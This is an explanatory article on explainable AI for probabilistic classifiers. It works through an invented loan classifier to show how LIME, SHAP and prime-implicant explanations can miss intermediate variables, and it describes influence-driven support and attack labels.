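# Explaining probabilistic classifiers through their intermediate variables

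## Probabilistic classifiers and the variables inside them

A probabilistic classifier takes a set of inputs, assigns a probability to each possible value of an output, and predicts the most probable value. Credit-scoring models, spam filters and diagnostic programs can all take this form. Many classifiers also compute other quantities between input and output. A medical model, for example, may infer a syndrome from a patient's symptoms and then infer the disease from the syndrome. The syndrome is an intermediate variable, neither an input nor the output. The model computes its value or probability and uses the result to predict the disease. Most methods for explaining predictions leave such variables out. The best known are attribution methods, which score each input by its contribution to the output. A smaller body of work, mostly on classifiers built from Bayesian networks, includes intermediate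 variables in the explanation.

### From probabilities to predictions

The posterior probability of a value is the probability that a model gives it after taking the inputs into account. For an output Y and inputs x, this is written P(Y = y | x) and read as "the probability that Y equals y, given x". The classifier computes this probability for every possible y and predicts the y with the highest one. Bielza and Larrañaga (2014), in their survey *Discrete Bayesian Network Classifiers*, state that this rule is the best available when every mistake leads to the same loss. When losses differ, the better rule is to pick the value with the lowest expected loss. For example, a lender who loses twice as much on a wrongly approved loan as on a wrongly refused one should approve only when the probability that approval is right exceeds two thirds. Work on explanation usually ignores differences in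 loss and uses the simple rule, which for a two-valued output means a threshold of one half.

A Bayesian network is one way to organise the probabilities. As Lacave and Díez (2002), in *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks*, define it, the network has two parts. One is a directed graph without cycles, in which each node is a variable. The other is a table for each node, which holds the probability of every value of that node given the values of its parents, the nodes with arrows into it. Multiplying the right entry from each table gives the probability of any complete assignment of values:

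P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

A full joint table for ten two-valued variables needs 1,023 numbers, while a network in which no variable has more than two parents needs at most 40. The network needs fewer because each missing arrow stands for an assumption that some variables are independent of others. To use the network as a classifier, one fixes the known values, called the evidence, and computes the posterior probability of the output.

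Naive Bayes is the simplest Bayesian network classifier. The output is the only parent of every input, and the inputs are independent of one another given the output. The posterior probability of an output value c is then proportional to P(c) × P(x₁ | c) × … × P(xₙ | c). *Influence-Driven Explanations for Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Rago, Albini and colleagues, 2020) uses a small model of this kind to predict rain from temperature and air pressure. The prior probability of rain is 0.67. Medium temperature has a probability of 0.25 if it rains and 0.49 if it does not, and low pressure has a probability of 0.75 if it rains and 0.02 if it does not. On a day with medium temperature and low pressure, the product for rain is 0.67 × 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.126, and the product for no rain is 0.33 × 0.49 × 0.02, or about 0.003. Dividing the product for rain by the sum of the two gives a posterior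 probability of rain of about 0.97.

Naive Bayes has no intermediate variables between its inputs and its output. Logarithms turn its product of probabilities into a sum with one term for each input, and Bielza and Larrañaga describe software that draws those terms as bars or on a nomogram, a chart with a scale for each input. A list of each input's contribution therefore includes every step of the calculation. The arrows run from rain to temperature and pressure, but the classifier infers rain from temperature and pressure, so an arrow in a Bayesian network does not always point in the direction of inference.

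### Chain classifiers

In the model that Rago and colleagues describe, a second naive Bayes classifier takes the first classifier's rain prediction as an input, along with wind and temperature, and predicts whether to play outside. For low wind, medium temperature and low pressure, the first classifier predicts rain and the second predicts staying in. Together they form a chain classifier, in which the result of one classifier is an input to the next.

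Classifier chains come from multi-label classification, where a model predicts several labels for the same case, such as all the subjects a news article covers. *Classifier Chains* (Read, Pfahringer and colleagues, 2019) defines a chain broadly, as one classifier per label in any acyclic arrangement, where each classifier passes its output to the later ones it links to. *Bayesian Chain Classifiers for Multidimensional Classification* (Zaragoza, Sucar and colleagues, 2011) builds such chains from Bayesian classifiers.

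An earlier label can help a classifier predict a later one, as an example from Read and colleagues shows. Take two inputs, each 0 or 1, and a label called XOR that is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. No straight line through the plane of the two inputs separates the XOR cases from the rest, so a linear classifier given only the inputs must fail. Suppose an earlier classifier predicts OR, which is 1 when at least one input is 1, and passes its result to the XOR classifier along with the inputs. XOR equals twice OR minus the sum of the inputs in all four cases, and a linear classifier can learn that. An explanation of the XOR prediction based only on the two inputs would omit OR, the variable that made the prediction possible.

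Under hard passing, each classifier in the chain passes on only the most probable value of its variable, and the next classifier treats that value as certain. Under soft passing, it passes on the whole probability distribution, and the next classifier averages its output over all the values, weighted by their probabilities. Standard chains use hard passing, which Read and colleagues call greedy because it chooses the most probable value at each step. In their example with three labels, the greedy method selects the combination 1, 0, 1, which has probability 0.268, and misses 0, 1, 0, which has probability 0.288. Checking every combination would find the better one, but the number of combinations doubles with each added label.

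Hard passing also lets errors spread from one classifier to the next. The later classifiers in a standard chain learn from the true values of the earlier labels, but at prediction time they receive estimates, some of which are wrong. *Rectifying Classifier Chains for Multi-Label Classification* (2019) tests a remedy called nested stacking, which trains the later classifiers on predicted labels from the start. Nested stacking did not consistently beat ordinary chains, but it seemed to help on data sets with many labels or with low accuracy on the individual labels, where errors can spread most. A wrong final answer may therefore come from an error in an earlier label that the user never sees.

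### Labels handed on and variables summed over

The intermediate variable in a chain is normally a label whose value was recorded for the training cases. Its classifier therefore learned from known answers, and anyone with the records can check how often it is right. Read and colleagues compare a chain to a neural network with several layers, but note that the chain's inner nodes are not hidden in the usual sense, because their values appear in the training data.

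A Bayesian network can also contain variables that nobody has observed for the case at hand. The classifier does not need to settle on a value for such a variable. It sums over the possibilities:

P(Y = y | x) = Σₘ P(Y = y | m, x) × P(m | x)

where m runs over the values of the unobserved variable. Soft passing performs this same sum. The variable may be something an expert put into the network under a familiar name, like the syndrome in the medical example. It may also be something an algorithm added because the model fitted badly without it. Bielza and Larrañaga describe several repairs to naive Bayes that work this way. One inserts a single hidden variable between the output and all the inputs, and another builds a whole tree of hidden variables. An algorithm can learn how many values a variable of this sort should have and how they relate to the inputs, but it cannot supply a name, and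 an explanation that mentions the variable first has to find out what it stands for.

This difference also changes the form of the explanation. If a chain passes on only the value "high income", the explanation can state that value and continue from it. A network that sums over high and low income uses both values to compute its answer, so an explanation that mentions only the likelier one omits part of the sum.

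### A loan classifier

The following example is an invented loan classifier, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic short. Its inputs are A, which is 1 when the applicant is self-employed, and B, which is 1 when the applicant has large savings. The intermediate variable M is 1 when the classifier classifies the applicant's income as high. The output Y is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. The first table gives the probability of high income for each pair of inputs.

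| A (self-employed) | B (large savings) | P(M = 1 given A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The second gives the probability of approval for each combination of income and employment.

| M (income judged high) | A (self-employed) | P(Y = 1 given M, A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

The classifier has links from A to M, from B to M, from M to Y and from A to Y. It has no link from B to Y, so savings can affect approval only through the judgement about income. In *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation*, Albini, Rago and colleagues (2023) call a set of links like this a structural description, because it records which variables the classifier uses to compute which others.

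The applicant whose result needs explaining is self-employed and has large savings, so A = 1 and B = 1. The probability of high income is 0.9. With soft passing, the classifier weighs both possibilities:

P(Y = 1) = 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54 + 0.01 = 0.55

With hard passing, it treats M = 1 as certain and reads 0.6 from the second table. Both figures are above one half, so the applicant gets the loan either way. The same steps give these results for the other three pairs of inputs.

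| A, B | P(M = 1) | P(Y = 1), soft passing | P(Y = 1), hard passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| 0, 1 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.4 |
| 1, 0 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 0, 0 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.4 |

Soft and hard passing lead to different decisions in the second row, although both use the same two tables. An applicant with large savings who is not self-employed has a 0.3 probability of high income. Soft passing gives 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55, so the classifier approves the application. Hard passing discards the 0.3 probability and treats the income as low, which gives 0.4, so the classifier refuses it.

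An exhaustive search through a chain finds the most probable combination of M and Y, which also leads to refusal for this applicant. Low income with refusal has probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, more than any other combination. Soft passing leads to approval because it adds the probabilities of the two combinations that include approval, 0.27 with high income and 0.28 with low income, for a total of 0.55.

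### What there is to explain

Explaining a classifier can mean several things. In their review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks, Lacave and Díez distinguish between explanations of the evidence, the model and the reasoning.

Explaining the evidence means finding the values of the unobserved variables that best account for the observations. Suppose an auditor knows that the applicant was self-employed, had large savings and was approved, and wants to know what the income judgement probably was. Approval had probability 0.55, of which 0.54 came from cases where income was judged high, so the probability that income was judged high is now 0.54 / 0.55, or about 0.98. In medicine, the same procedure yields a diagnosis. The procedure identifies the most probable values but does not show why they are the most probable.

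Explaining the model means showing what the classifier contains. For the loan classifier, this is the four links and the two tables. The explanation is the same for every applicant. It helps the people who build and correct the model, and it can teach newcomers about the domain.

Explaining the reasoning means showing how the classifier got from its inputs to its answer in a single case. Lacave and Díez include three sorts of question: why the system reached its result, why it did not reach another one the user expected, and what it would have concluded from different inputs. The last is easy to answer for the loan classifier, which would have given the self-employed applicant a 0.25 probability of approval with small savings. Albini and colleagues place their method mainly under the first question. Intermediate variables matter most there because a system can reach a correct answer through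 an incorrect step, as Lacave and Díez point out, and an evaluator who sees only inputs and outputs will not catch it.

Their review also distinguishes describing from helping someone understand, and it counts displaying intermediate results as describing. Printing "probability of high income: 0.9" beside the loan decision would be a description, but the applicant would still have to work out how savings were relevant.

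Chajewska and Halpern (1997), in *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems*, distinguish explaining a fact from explaining a belief. Wet grass does not explain why it is raining, because it does not cause rain. But it may well explain why a friend believes that it rained last night, if noticing the wet grass led the friend to that belief. Likewise, a symptom does not explain a disease, though it may explain a doctor's belief that the patient has the disease. Chajewska and Halpern hold that both kinds of explanation are causal, one giving the cause of a fact and the other the cause of a belief.

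A classifier's output is closer to a belief than to a fact about the world. An applicant's large savings help explain why the classifier gives high income a probability of 0.9, because changing that input to 0 lowers the probability to 0.3. They are a poor explanation of why the applicant earns a lot, since the income more plausibly produced the savings than the reverse. Rago and colleagues likewise treat the links in their explanations as causal with respect to the classifier, not the world. A bank could therefore explain its model's reasoning accurately without telling the applicant anything true about how people come to have high incomes.

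Bayesian networks need explaining even though their form is explicit, graphical and interpretable, which Bielza and Larrañaga list first among their advantages. They are easier to interpret than a large neural network, but Lacave and Díez observe that the graph becomes harder to read as the network grows, which is why some software lets the user collapse parts of it. They also point out that the reasoning itself can be unfamiliar, which a better drawing would not fix. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, reasoned with rules and could explain a conclusion by listing the rules it had applied. A Bayesian network combines evidence according to the probability calculus, whether or not people reason that way, so a faithful record of its steps may not resemble any reasoning the reader would recognise. Chajewska and Halpern go further and say that even a simple inference in a small domain can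 seem counterintuitive.

The loan classifier is about as small as such a model can be, and its two tables contain every number in it. But 0.55 is not in either table. To calculate it, a reader needs two multiplications and an addition, and has to know that the classifier uses soft passing. A reader who guessed wrong about the type of passing would also get the decision wrong for the applicant with large savings who is not self-employed.

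## Why explanations of inputs and outputs can misdescribe a classifier

The most widely used explanation methods submit applications to the loan classifier and base their explanations on the probabilities it returns, without reading its two tables. This lets them handle almost any classifier, including one whose owner keeps its workings secret. They produce input-output explanations, which mention only the input variables and the output. Every statement such an explanation makes about outputs can be correct, and it can still give the reader a wrong idea of how the classifier reached its answer.

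### Scoring each input

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) imitates the classifier near one case with a model simple enough to read. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, start by describing the case as a list of ones and zeros, for example which words a document contains. They switch some of the ones to zero at random, many times over, and run the classifier on each variant. Each variant gets a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original case and σ controls how fast the weight falls with distance. They then choose a small number of features and fit a linear model g to the classifier's outputs f, making this sum as small as possible:

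Σ weight(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where z runs over the variants. The coefficients of g are the explanation.

The loan classifier has only four kinds of applicant, so the linear model can be fitted to all of them. With soft passing and equal weights, the best fit is 0.40 − 0.10A + 0.20B. If each changed input cuts a variant's weight to a quarter, the coefficients for the self-employed applicant with large savings become −0.04 for A and +0.26 for B. The equally weighted model gives this applicant 0.50, while the classifier gives 0.55, because no linear function of A and B matches all four outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that a linear explanation may be unfaithful where the classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the case, and suggest reporting an estimate of the fit with it.

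SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a payout among players who earned it together. The inputs are the players. The payout, as *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) puts it, is the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. Input i receives

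φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the expected output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest vary at random. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i. So φᵢ is the average change in the expected output on learning input i, taken over every order in which one could learn the inputs.

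Suppose that A and B are independent and that each equals 1 with probability 0.5. For the loan applicant, v is then 0.45 with nothing known, 0.40 with only A known, 0.55 with only B known, and 0.55 with both known.

φ_A = ½ (0.40 − 0.45) + ½ (0.55 − 0.55) = −0.025

φ_B = ½ (0.55 − 0.45) + ½ (0.55 − 0.40) = +0.125

The two add up to 0.10, the gap between this applicant's 0.55 and the average of 0.45. LIME does not guarantee such a match. Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of scores, only one satisfies three desirable properties at once. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) lists them as local accuracy (the scores add up to the prediction), missingness (an absent input gets no score) and consistency (an input's score does not fall when the model changes so that the input contributes more). Exact Shapley values take a lot of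 computation, since each additional input doubles the number of sets, and the general-purpose approximation assumes that the inputs are independent.

### Naming the inputs that settle a decision

Other methods identify which inputs were enough for the decision instead of giving scores. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, convert the network into a decision diagram, a flowchart that tests one input at a time and ends in yes or no. They compute two kinds of explanation from this diagram, which always gives the same decision as the network. For a positive decision, a minimum-cardinality explanation keeps as few of the case's positive features as possible and turns the others negative without changing the decision. A prime-implicant explanation is a set of input values that guarantees the decision whatever the other inputs are,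 and every value in the set is needed for that guarantee.

One example is a university admissions classifier that admits a first-time applicant who has work experience and a good grade average and has passed the entrance exam. The only minimum-cardinality explanation for this decision is work experience and grades. There are three prime-implicant explanations: work experience and grades; work experience, first application and exam; and first application, exam and grades. Prime-implicant explanations can be long. In a classifier that predicts a US congressman's party from 16 votes, the shortest one for any decision fixes nine votes.

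With soft passing, the loan classifier approves exactly the applicants with large savings, so B = 1 is the whole explanation of either kind. With hard passing, it approves only self-employed applicants with large savings, so the explanation must include both A = 1 and B = 1. Here an input-output method detects an internal difference only because that difference changes some decisions.

Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, calls prime-implicant explanations abductive, because they answer "why?", and argues that they should replace methods like LIME and SHAP. He objects that explanations from those methods can be consistent with opposite predictions, including one that fits both an approved and a declined loan application. A prime-implicant explanation is by definition consistent with only one prediction. This makes it a useful test case for what follows,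 because any errors in its description of the classifier cannot come from sampling error or a poor linear fit.

*Persuasive Contrastive Explanations for Bayesian Networks* (Koopman and Renooij, 2021) answers the question "why this outcome instead of that one?" in two parts. The first is a minimal set of observed values that is sufficient for the actual outcome, which extends the prime-implicant idea to outputs with more than two values. The second is a minimal set of changed values that would have produced the outcome the user expected, with all other values unchanged. The method finds both by arranging all subsets of the observed variables in a lattice and searching it from the full set downwards. The search can skip many candidates because, if a set of values is sufficient for the actual outcome, changing only the variables outside it can never produce another one. If the loan classifier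 refuses a self-employed applicant with small savings, the explanation is that small savings were sufficient for refusal and large savings would have led to approval.

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) compute linear explanations that use at most a set number of coefficients and exactly reproduce the classifier's output for the case being explained. In their experiments, LIME kept to the size limit but systematically failed to reproduce that output. Their explanations were also better than LIME's at grouping the case with others that get similar outputs. But their method still treats the classifier as a black box that answers queries, and makes no assumption about its structure.

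### One set of outputs, several mechanisms

Suppose the lender replaces the loan classifier with a lookup table of its four soft outputs: 0.55, 0.55, 0.25 and 0.45. The table contains no judgement about income. Given the same settings and random samples, LIME returns the same coefficients as before. SHAP still returns −0.025 and +0.125, and the prime-implicant and contrastive explanations don't change either, because all of these methods compute their results from the outputs alone.

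Shih and colleagues write that their decision function describes what the classifier does "independently of how the classifier is implemented". They also convert latent-tree classifiers, which have hidden variables between the output and the inputs, into diagrams that test only the inputs, so the hidden variables are gone before the explanation begins.

A small decision tree is a less artificial example than a lookup table, and it gives the same four outputs as the original classifier. It checks savings first and returns 0.55 if they are large. Otherwise, it checks employment and returns 0.25 for the self-employed and 0.45 for everyone else. For the applicant with A = 1 and B = 1, the tree never uses employment, whereas the original classifier uses it twice, once to estimate income and once to decide on the loan. A reader who has only the SHAP scores, or only the explanation "large savings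 were sufficient", cannot tell which of these classifiers the lender is using.

### Effects that cancel

Those two uses of employment have opposite effects on approval. Among applicants with large savings, changing A from 0 to 1 raises the probability of high income from 0.3 to 0.9. A judgement of high income raises the probability of approval by 0.5, whether the applicant is self-employed (from 0.1 to 0.6) or not (from 0.4 to 0.9). In the approval table, however, being self-employed directly lowers the probability of approval by 0.3 at either income level.

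Through income: (0.9 − 0.3) × 0.5 = +0.30

Directly: −0.30

The total effect is zero, so both applicants with large savings have a 0.55 probability of approval. The sizes of the two effects do not depend on which is calculated first, because income and employment do not interact in the approval table. With small savings, self-employment raises the probability of high income only from 0.1 to 0.3. This adds 0.10 to the probability of approval, but the direct effect subtracts 0.30, so the total effect is −0.20.

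Neither the +0.30 nor the −0.30 appears in any of the explanations above. The prime-implicant explanation omits employment. That is correct about the decision, but it leaves out a direct penalty as large as the difference that savings make for this applicant. More samples would not help, because changing A changes both effects. Separating them requires holding the income judgement fixed while changing employment, which only someone who knows that the classifier judges income can do.

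### Credit for an input that changes nothing

SHAP does give employment a score of −0.025, but for another reason. The score comes from the ordering in which A becomes known before B. At that stage, the expected output still averages over applicants with small savings, for whom self-employment lowers the probability of approval. The actual applicant has large savings, so changing A alone leaves the output at 0.55.

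Albini and colleagues give a similar example with an invented financial classifier that predicts a problematic external event. SHAP assigns +0.03 to a currency devaluation, although removing the devaluation alone would leave the probability of the event at 1. They call the positive score misleading because it suggests that the devaluation contributed to the result.

A SHAP score correctly gives an input's share of the difference from the average, and it isn't meant to predict the effect of changing that input alone. But the share depends on the choice of average. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes a version of the Shapley method that starts from a fixed baseline case and switches the inputs one at a time to their actual values, averaging over all orders. If the baseline is an applicant who is not self-employed and does not have large savings,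 employment scores −0.10. Suppose instead that half of all applicants are self-employed, that 80 per cent of them have large savings against 20 per cent of the others, and that the averages follow these rates. Employment then scores +0.005, so the sign of the score changes even though the classifier is the same.

Unlike the cancelling effects, this problem can be detected without looking inside the classifier. Anyone who can rerun the classifier on the same applicant with A = 0 will see that the output does not change.

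### Links the classifier does not contain

An explanation can also connect variables that the classifier does not. In the weather model from the previous section, wind affects the decision to play outside, but the rain classifier does not use it. If a user wants explanations of both results, an input-output explanation considers a link from every input to every result. Rago and colleagues point out that this includes a link from wind to rain.

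Whether wind then gets a nonzero score for rain depends on the method. An exact Shapley value computed with independent inputs would be zero, since wind never changes the probability of rain. If the averages follow real weather data, wind can get credit that belongs to pressure, because windy days may also be days of low pressure. LIME can make a similar mistake. Albini and colleagues added irrelevant inputs to trained classifiers and found that these inputs played a role in LIME's explanations.

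A milder version of the mistake is much more common. SHAP gives savings +0.125 for the loan, and a diagram of that result would show an arrow from savings to approval. The loan classifier has no direct link between the two, since savings count only through the judgement about income. Someone who takes the arrow literally will think the lender rewards savings in themselves. Albini and colleagues compared LIME and SHAP explanations with the structure of trained classifiers and found links of this kind systematically. The arrow is accurate as a statement about total effect, which is probably all that most users of SHAP intend, but the explanation doesn't show whether that effect is direct or passes through an intermediate variable.

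### The case for ignoring the inside

Sundararajan and colleagues argue that an explanation should depend only on inputs and outputs. They make implementation invariance a basic requirement, meaning that an attribution method must give identical attributions to two networks whose outputs are equal for all inputs. They argue this because an attribution is defined as dividing the credit or blame for an output among the inputs, without reference to the implementation.

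They also have a practical worry that users could read meaning into an accident of training. A neural network often has more parameters than it needs, so two different settings of those parameters can compute exactly the same function, and chance events in training may decide which setting the network ends up with. Attributions that differed between the two settings would reflect that accident. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) repeats the concern, noting that if attributions could differ between networks that compute the same function, they might carry information about a model's architecture.

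SHAP meets this requirement, but some other well-known methods, including DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, do not. These two methods pass a score from a network's output back through its layers to its inputs. With ordinary gradients, the chain rule gives the same result whether or not the calculation goes through an intermediate quantity. But these methods replace gradients with differences over finite steps, for which the chain rule does not hold in general, so their scores can change when someone rewrites the network in an equivalent form.

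This is a good objection to DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation. Their calculations go through the intermediate units, but their explanations list only inputs. The reader therefore gets an explanation that depends on the implementation but learns nothing about the implementation from it.

However, passing this test does not show that an explanation is the correct one. Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, adds up the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the input. For a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number, while the Shapley method gives half to each. Both methods satisfy implementation invariance, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between them somewhat subjective.

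Albini and colleagues call the requirement "partly questionable". They argue that two internally different classifiers will rarely give exactly the same outputs, and that when they do, an explanation that reflects the difference may be useful, for instance in debugging. The argument from rarity is weak because, although separately trained classifiers will seldom agree everywhere, anyone can build an equivalent on purpose, as with the lookup table. Their argument about usefulness is stronger and can be extended.

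Implementation invariance follows from defining attribution as credit given to inputs. An explanation that includes intermediate variables makes a different kind of claim. "The classifier judged this applicant's income to be high, and that raised the probability of approval" is true of the loan classifier and false of the lookup table. If both had to receive the same explanation, the explainer would have to either omit this sentence for the loan classifier or say something false about the lookup table. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) adopts implementation invariance as a requirement, but allows that one could consider attribution methods that depend on how a model is implemented. The two sides are mostly describing different things, and to that extent they do not contradict each other.

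The worry that internal differences are accidents of training is also weaker when the intermediate variable has a name and recorded values. Two networks may arrange their unnamed units differently for reasons that matter to no one, but designers decide whether a lender's model estimates income, and that decision matters to applicants.

### Contesting, debugging and auditing

The refused applicant, who is self-employed with small savings, has a 0.25 probability of approval. If the applicant wants to know which change to the application would reverse the decision, only the outputs matter. Large savings would reverse it whether the lender uses the original classifier, the decision tree or the lookup table. Implementation invariance is the right standard for this question because a lender should not be able to change the advice by rewriting its software.

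But the applicant may want to dispute the reasoning. Suppose they can prove that their income is high, although the classifier gave this a probability of only 0.3. If the lender accepts the proof and sets M = 1, the probability of approval becomes 0.6 and the applicant gets the loan without saving more. An explanation in terms of employment and savings does not reveal this remedy, because it omits the mistaken judgement about income. The lookup table has no such remedy, and its input-output explanation leaves nothing out.

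Explanations of inputs and outputs can expose some faults in a classifier, although debugging usually requires examining its intermediate variables as well. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that told posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94 per cent accuracy. For one post, LIME's list of influential words showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". The list was enough to expose a fault in the training data, where "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the examples, 99 per cent of them in the atheism class.

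Explaining only inputs and outputs makes a fault in an intermediate step harder to find. Say the lender discovers that its income table overestimates the probability of high income for self-employed applicants with large savings, and lowers it from 0.9 to 0.6. Their probability of approval falls from 0.55 to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.40, and the classifier now refuses them. The overestimate had been masking the direct penalty. An engineer who knew about the two opposed effects would have expected this, but the original SHAP scores, with −0.025 for employment, don't indicate it.

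The kind of explanation an auditor needs depends on the rule being enforced. If the rule concerns outcomes, for example that self-employed applicants with large savings must do as well as others with the same savings, the two figures of 0.55 are enough to judge compliance. Two lenders whose classifiers give every applicant the same result should then both pass or both fail. If the rule instead forbids lenders from counting self-employment against an applicant once they have estimated income, the loan classifier breaks it by 0.30, and examining inputs and outputs will not reveal this. The lender could then switch to the lookup table, which makes no estimate of income, and comply with the letter of the rule without changing any decision. An auditor concerned about that possibility needs to explain the classifier's inputs and outputs as well as its intermediate variables.

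## Labelling each influence as support or attack

What Rago and colleagues call an influence-driven explanation shows a classifier's intermediate steps by keeping the links the classifier uses in its computation and marking the effect of each one in the case at hand. For the approved loan applicant, it would show that self-employment and large savings both made a judgement of high income more probable, that high income made approval more probable, and that self-employment also made approval less probable. None of the input-output methods could separate these two effects of self-employment.

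### From links to an explanation

An influence is a directed link from one variable to another that the classifier computes from the first. A naive Bayes classifier infers against the direction of its arrows, so Rago and colleagues reverse them, and each arrow from a classified variable c to a variable x becomes an influence of x on c. The loan classifier's four links already run in the direction of inference, so each is an influence.

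The user then chooses a set of labels and a test for each one. A test takes an influence and an input and returns true or false. Rago and colleagues call the set of labels and tests an explanation kit. The rest of the procedure is the same for every kit:

1. Start at the variable that needs explaining, here Y, and list its influencers, the variables with an influence on it.
2. Apply every test to each of these influences, and record the label of any test it passes.
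3. Do the same for each influencer that has influencers of its own.
4. Keep a variable only if a path of labelled influences connects it to Y.

The published pseudocode omits the check in step 4, so a programmer has to add it. Without the check, the algorithm continues to a variable's influencers even when that variable's own link to the output has no label. An explanation of the loan could then show savings supporting the income judgement without connecting the income judgement to approval.

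The definition allows several explanations of the same case, because one can often remove a variable and leave the rest connected. In the conference version of the paper, Rago and colleagues consider only the largest explanation, which is unique if no influence can have two labels at once. They also fit LIME and SHAP into the scheme by counting a positive score as support and a negative one as attack.

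### The monotonic test

Support and attack always refer to the target's current value, meaning the value the classifier predicts for it in this case. Under the monotonic test, x supports y if the current value of y is more probable with the actual value of x than with any other value of x. It attacks y if the current value is less probable than with any other value of x. In symbols, x supports y when

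P(y = current | x = actual, rest) > P(y = current | x = v, rest) for every other value v

and attacks y when the same holds with < in place of >. Here "rest" stands for the other influencers of y, which keep their values. For the applicant with A = 1 and B = 1, the current values are high income and approval.

| Influence | Probability of the target's current value | Probability after changing the influencer | Label |
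|---|---|---|---|
| A to M | 0.9 | 0.3 | support |
| B to M | 0.9 | 0.3 | support |
| M to Y | 0.6 | 0.1 | support |
| A to Y | 0.6 | 0.9 | attack |

The last two rows treat the income judgement as certain, as the classifier does with hard passing.

Some labels change for the self-employed applicant with small savings, whom the classifier refuses. The current values are now low income and refusal. Low income has probability 0.7, which would be 0.9 if the applicant were not self-employed, so A attacks M. Refusal has probability 0.9, which would be 0.6 without self-employment, so A supports Y. Self-employment still makes high income more probable and approval less probable, as it did for the first applicant, but both of its labels have switched because the current values are different. Someone comparing the two explanations without knowing this could easily conclude that the lender treats self-employment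 in opposite ways.

### Variables with more than two values

An influencer with three or more values can fail both halves of the monotonic test. Suppose the lender records savings as small, medium or large, and the corresponding probabilities of high income for self-employed applicants are 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. For an applicant with medium savings, the classifier predicts high income. The probability of 0.7 is above 0.3 but below 0.9, so the link from savings to income gets no label. Savings have no other link, so the explanation omits them, although small savings would have changed the income prediction to low.

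Rago and colleagues offer a weaker, stochastic test for such cases. It compares the current probability with an average over the influencer's other values:

average = Σ P(v) × P(y = current | x = v, rest) / Σ P(v)

where both sums run over every value v except the actual one, and P(v) is the prior probability of v. The influence is a support if the current probability is above this average and an attack if it is below.

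If small and large savings are equally common, the average is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.6, and medium savings support the judgement of high income. If the weights are 0.2 for small savings and 0.8 for large ones, the average is 0.06 + 0.72 = 0.78, and medium savings attack it. The label switches when large savings are twice as common as small ones. Two lenders with identical tables could give the same applicant the same probability but opposite labels, because their other customers differ. Comparing with the average is sensible if the applicant wants to know how they stand against a typical alternative, but the explanation has to state the comparison.

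In a two-page summary of the method, Rago and colleagues describe the average as covering all possible values, including the actual one. Including the actual value doesn't change the labels, because it moves the average towards the current probability but never past it.

The stochastic test assigns every label that the monotonic test does, and the two tests always agree when each influencer has two values, as in the original loan classifier. With more values, the stochastic test leaves a link unlabelled only when the current probability equals the average. Rago and colleagues recommend the monotonic test for users who want definite claims and can accept unlabelled links, and the stochastic test for users who want a more complete explanation.

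### Labels for reversing a decision

Both of these tests depend on probabilities. Albini, Rago and colleagues (2020), in *Relation-Based Counterfactual Explanations for Bayesian Network Classifiers*, had already defined two labels that use only the predicted values:

- x is a critical influence on y if the classifier has at least one case in which x differs and the other influencers of y do not, and y's predicted value differs in every such case.
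- x is a potential influence on y if it is not critical, but there is some setting of the other influencers at which changing x from its current value would change y from its current value.

For the approved applicant, the influences of A on M, B on M and M on Y are all critical. The influence of A on Y gets neither label, because changing employment alone never moves the probability of approval across 0.5. Depending on employment, that probability is 0.6 or 0.9 when income is high and 0.1 or 0.4 when income is low. The explanation therefore omits a direct penalty of 0.3.

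The same omission occurs beyond this example. In a naive Bayes classifier with a two-valued output, an input that the monotonic test labels as an attack can be neither critical nor potential. Changing it would make the current prediction more probable whatever the other inputs were, so it could never reverse the prediction. Counterfactual labels of this kind therefore identify only the inputs that supported the prediction and omit those that counted against it.

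Potential influences are useful when several inputs support the same decision and no single one is needed for it. The university admissions classifier from the previous section admits an applicant with all four qualifications, and no single change would reverse that decision, so none of the four inputs is critical, though all are potential. In a two-valued naive Bayes classifier, the critical inputs are exactly those that appear in every prime-implicant explanation, and this applicant's three prime-implicant explanations have no input in common.

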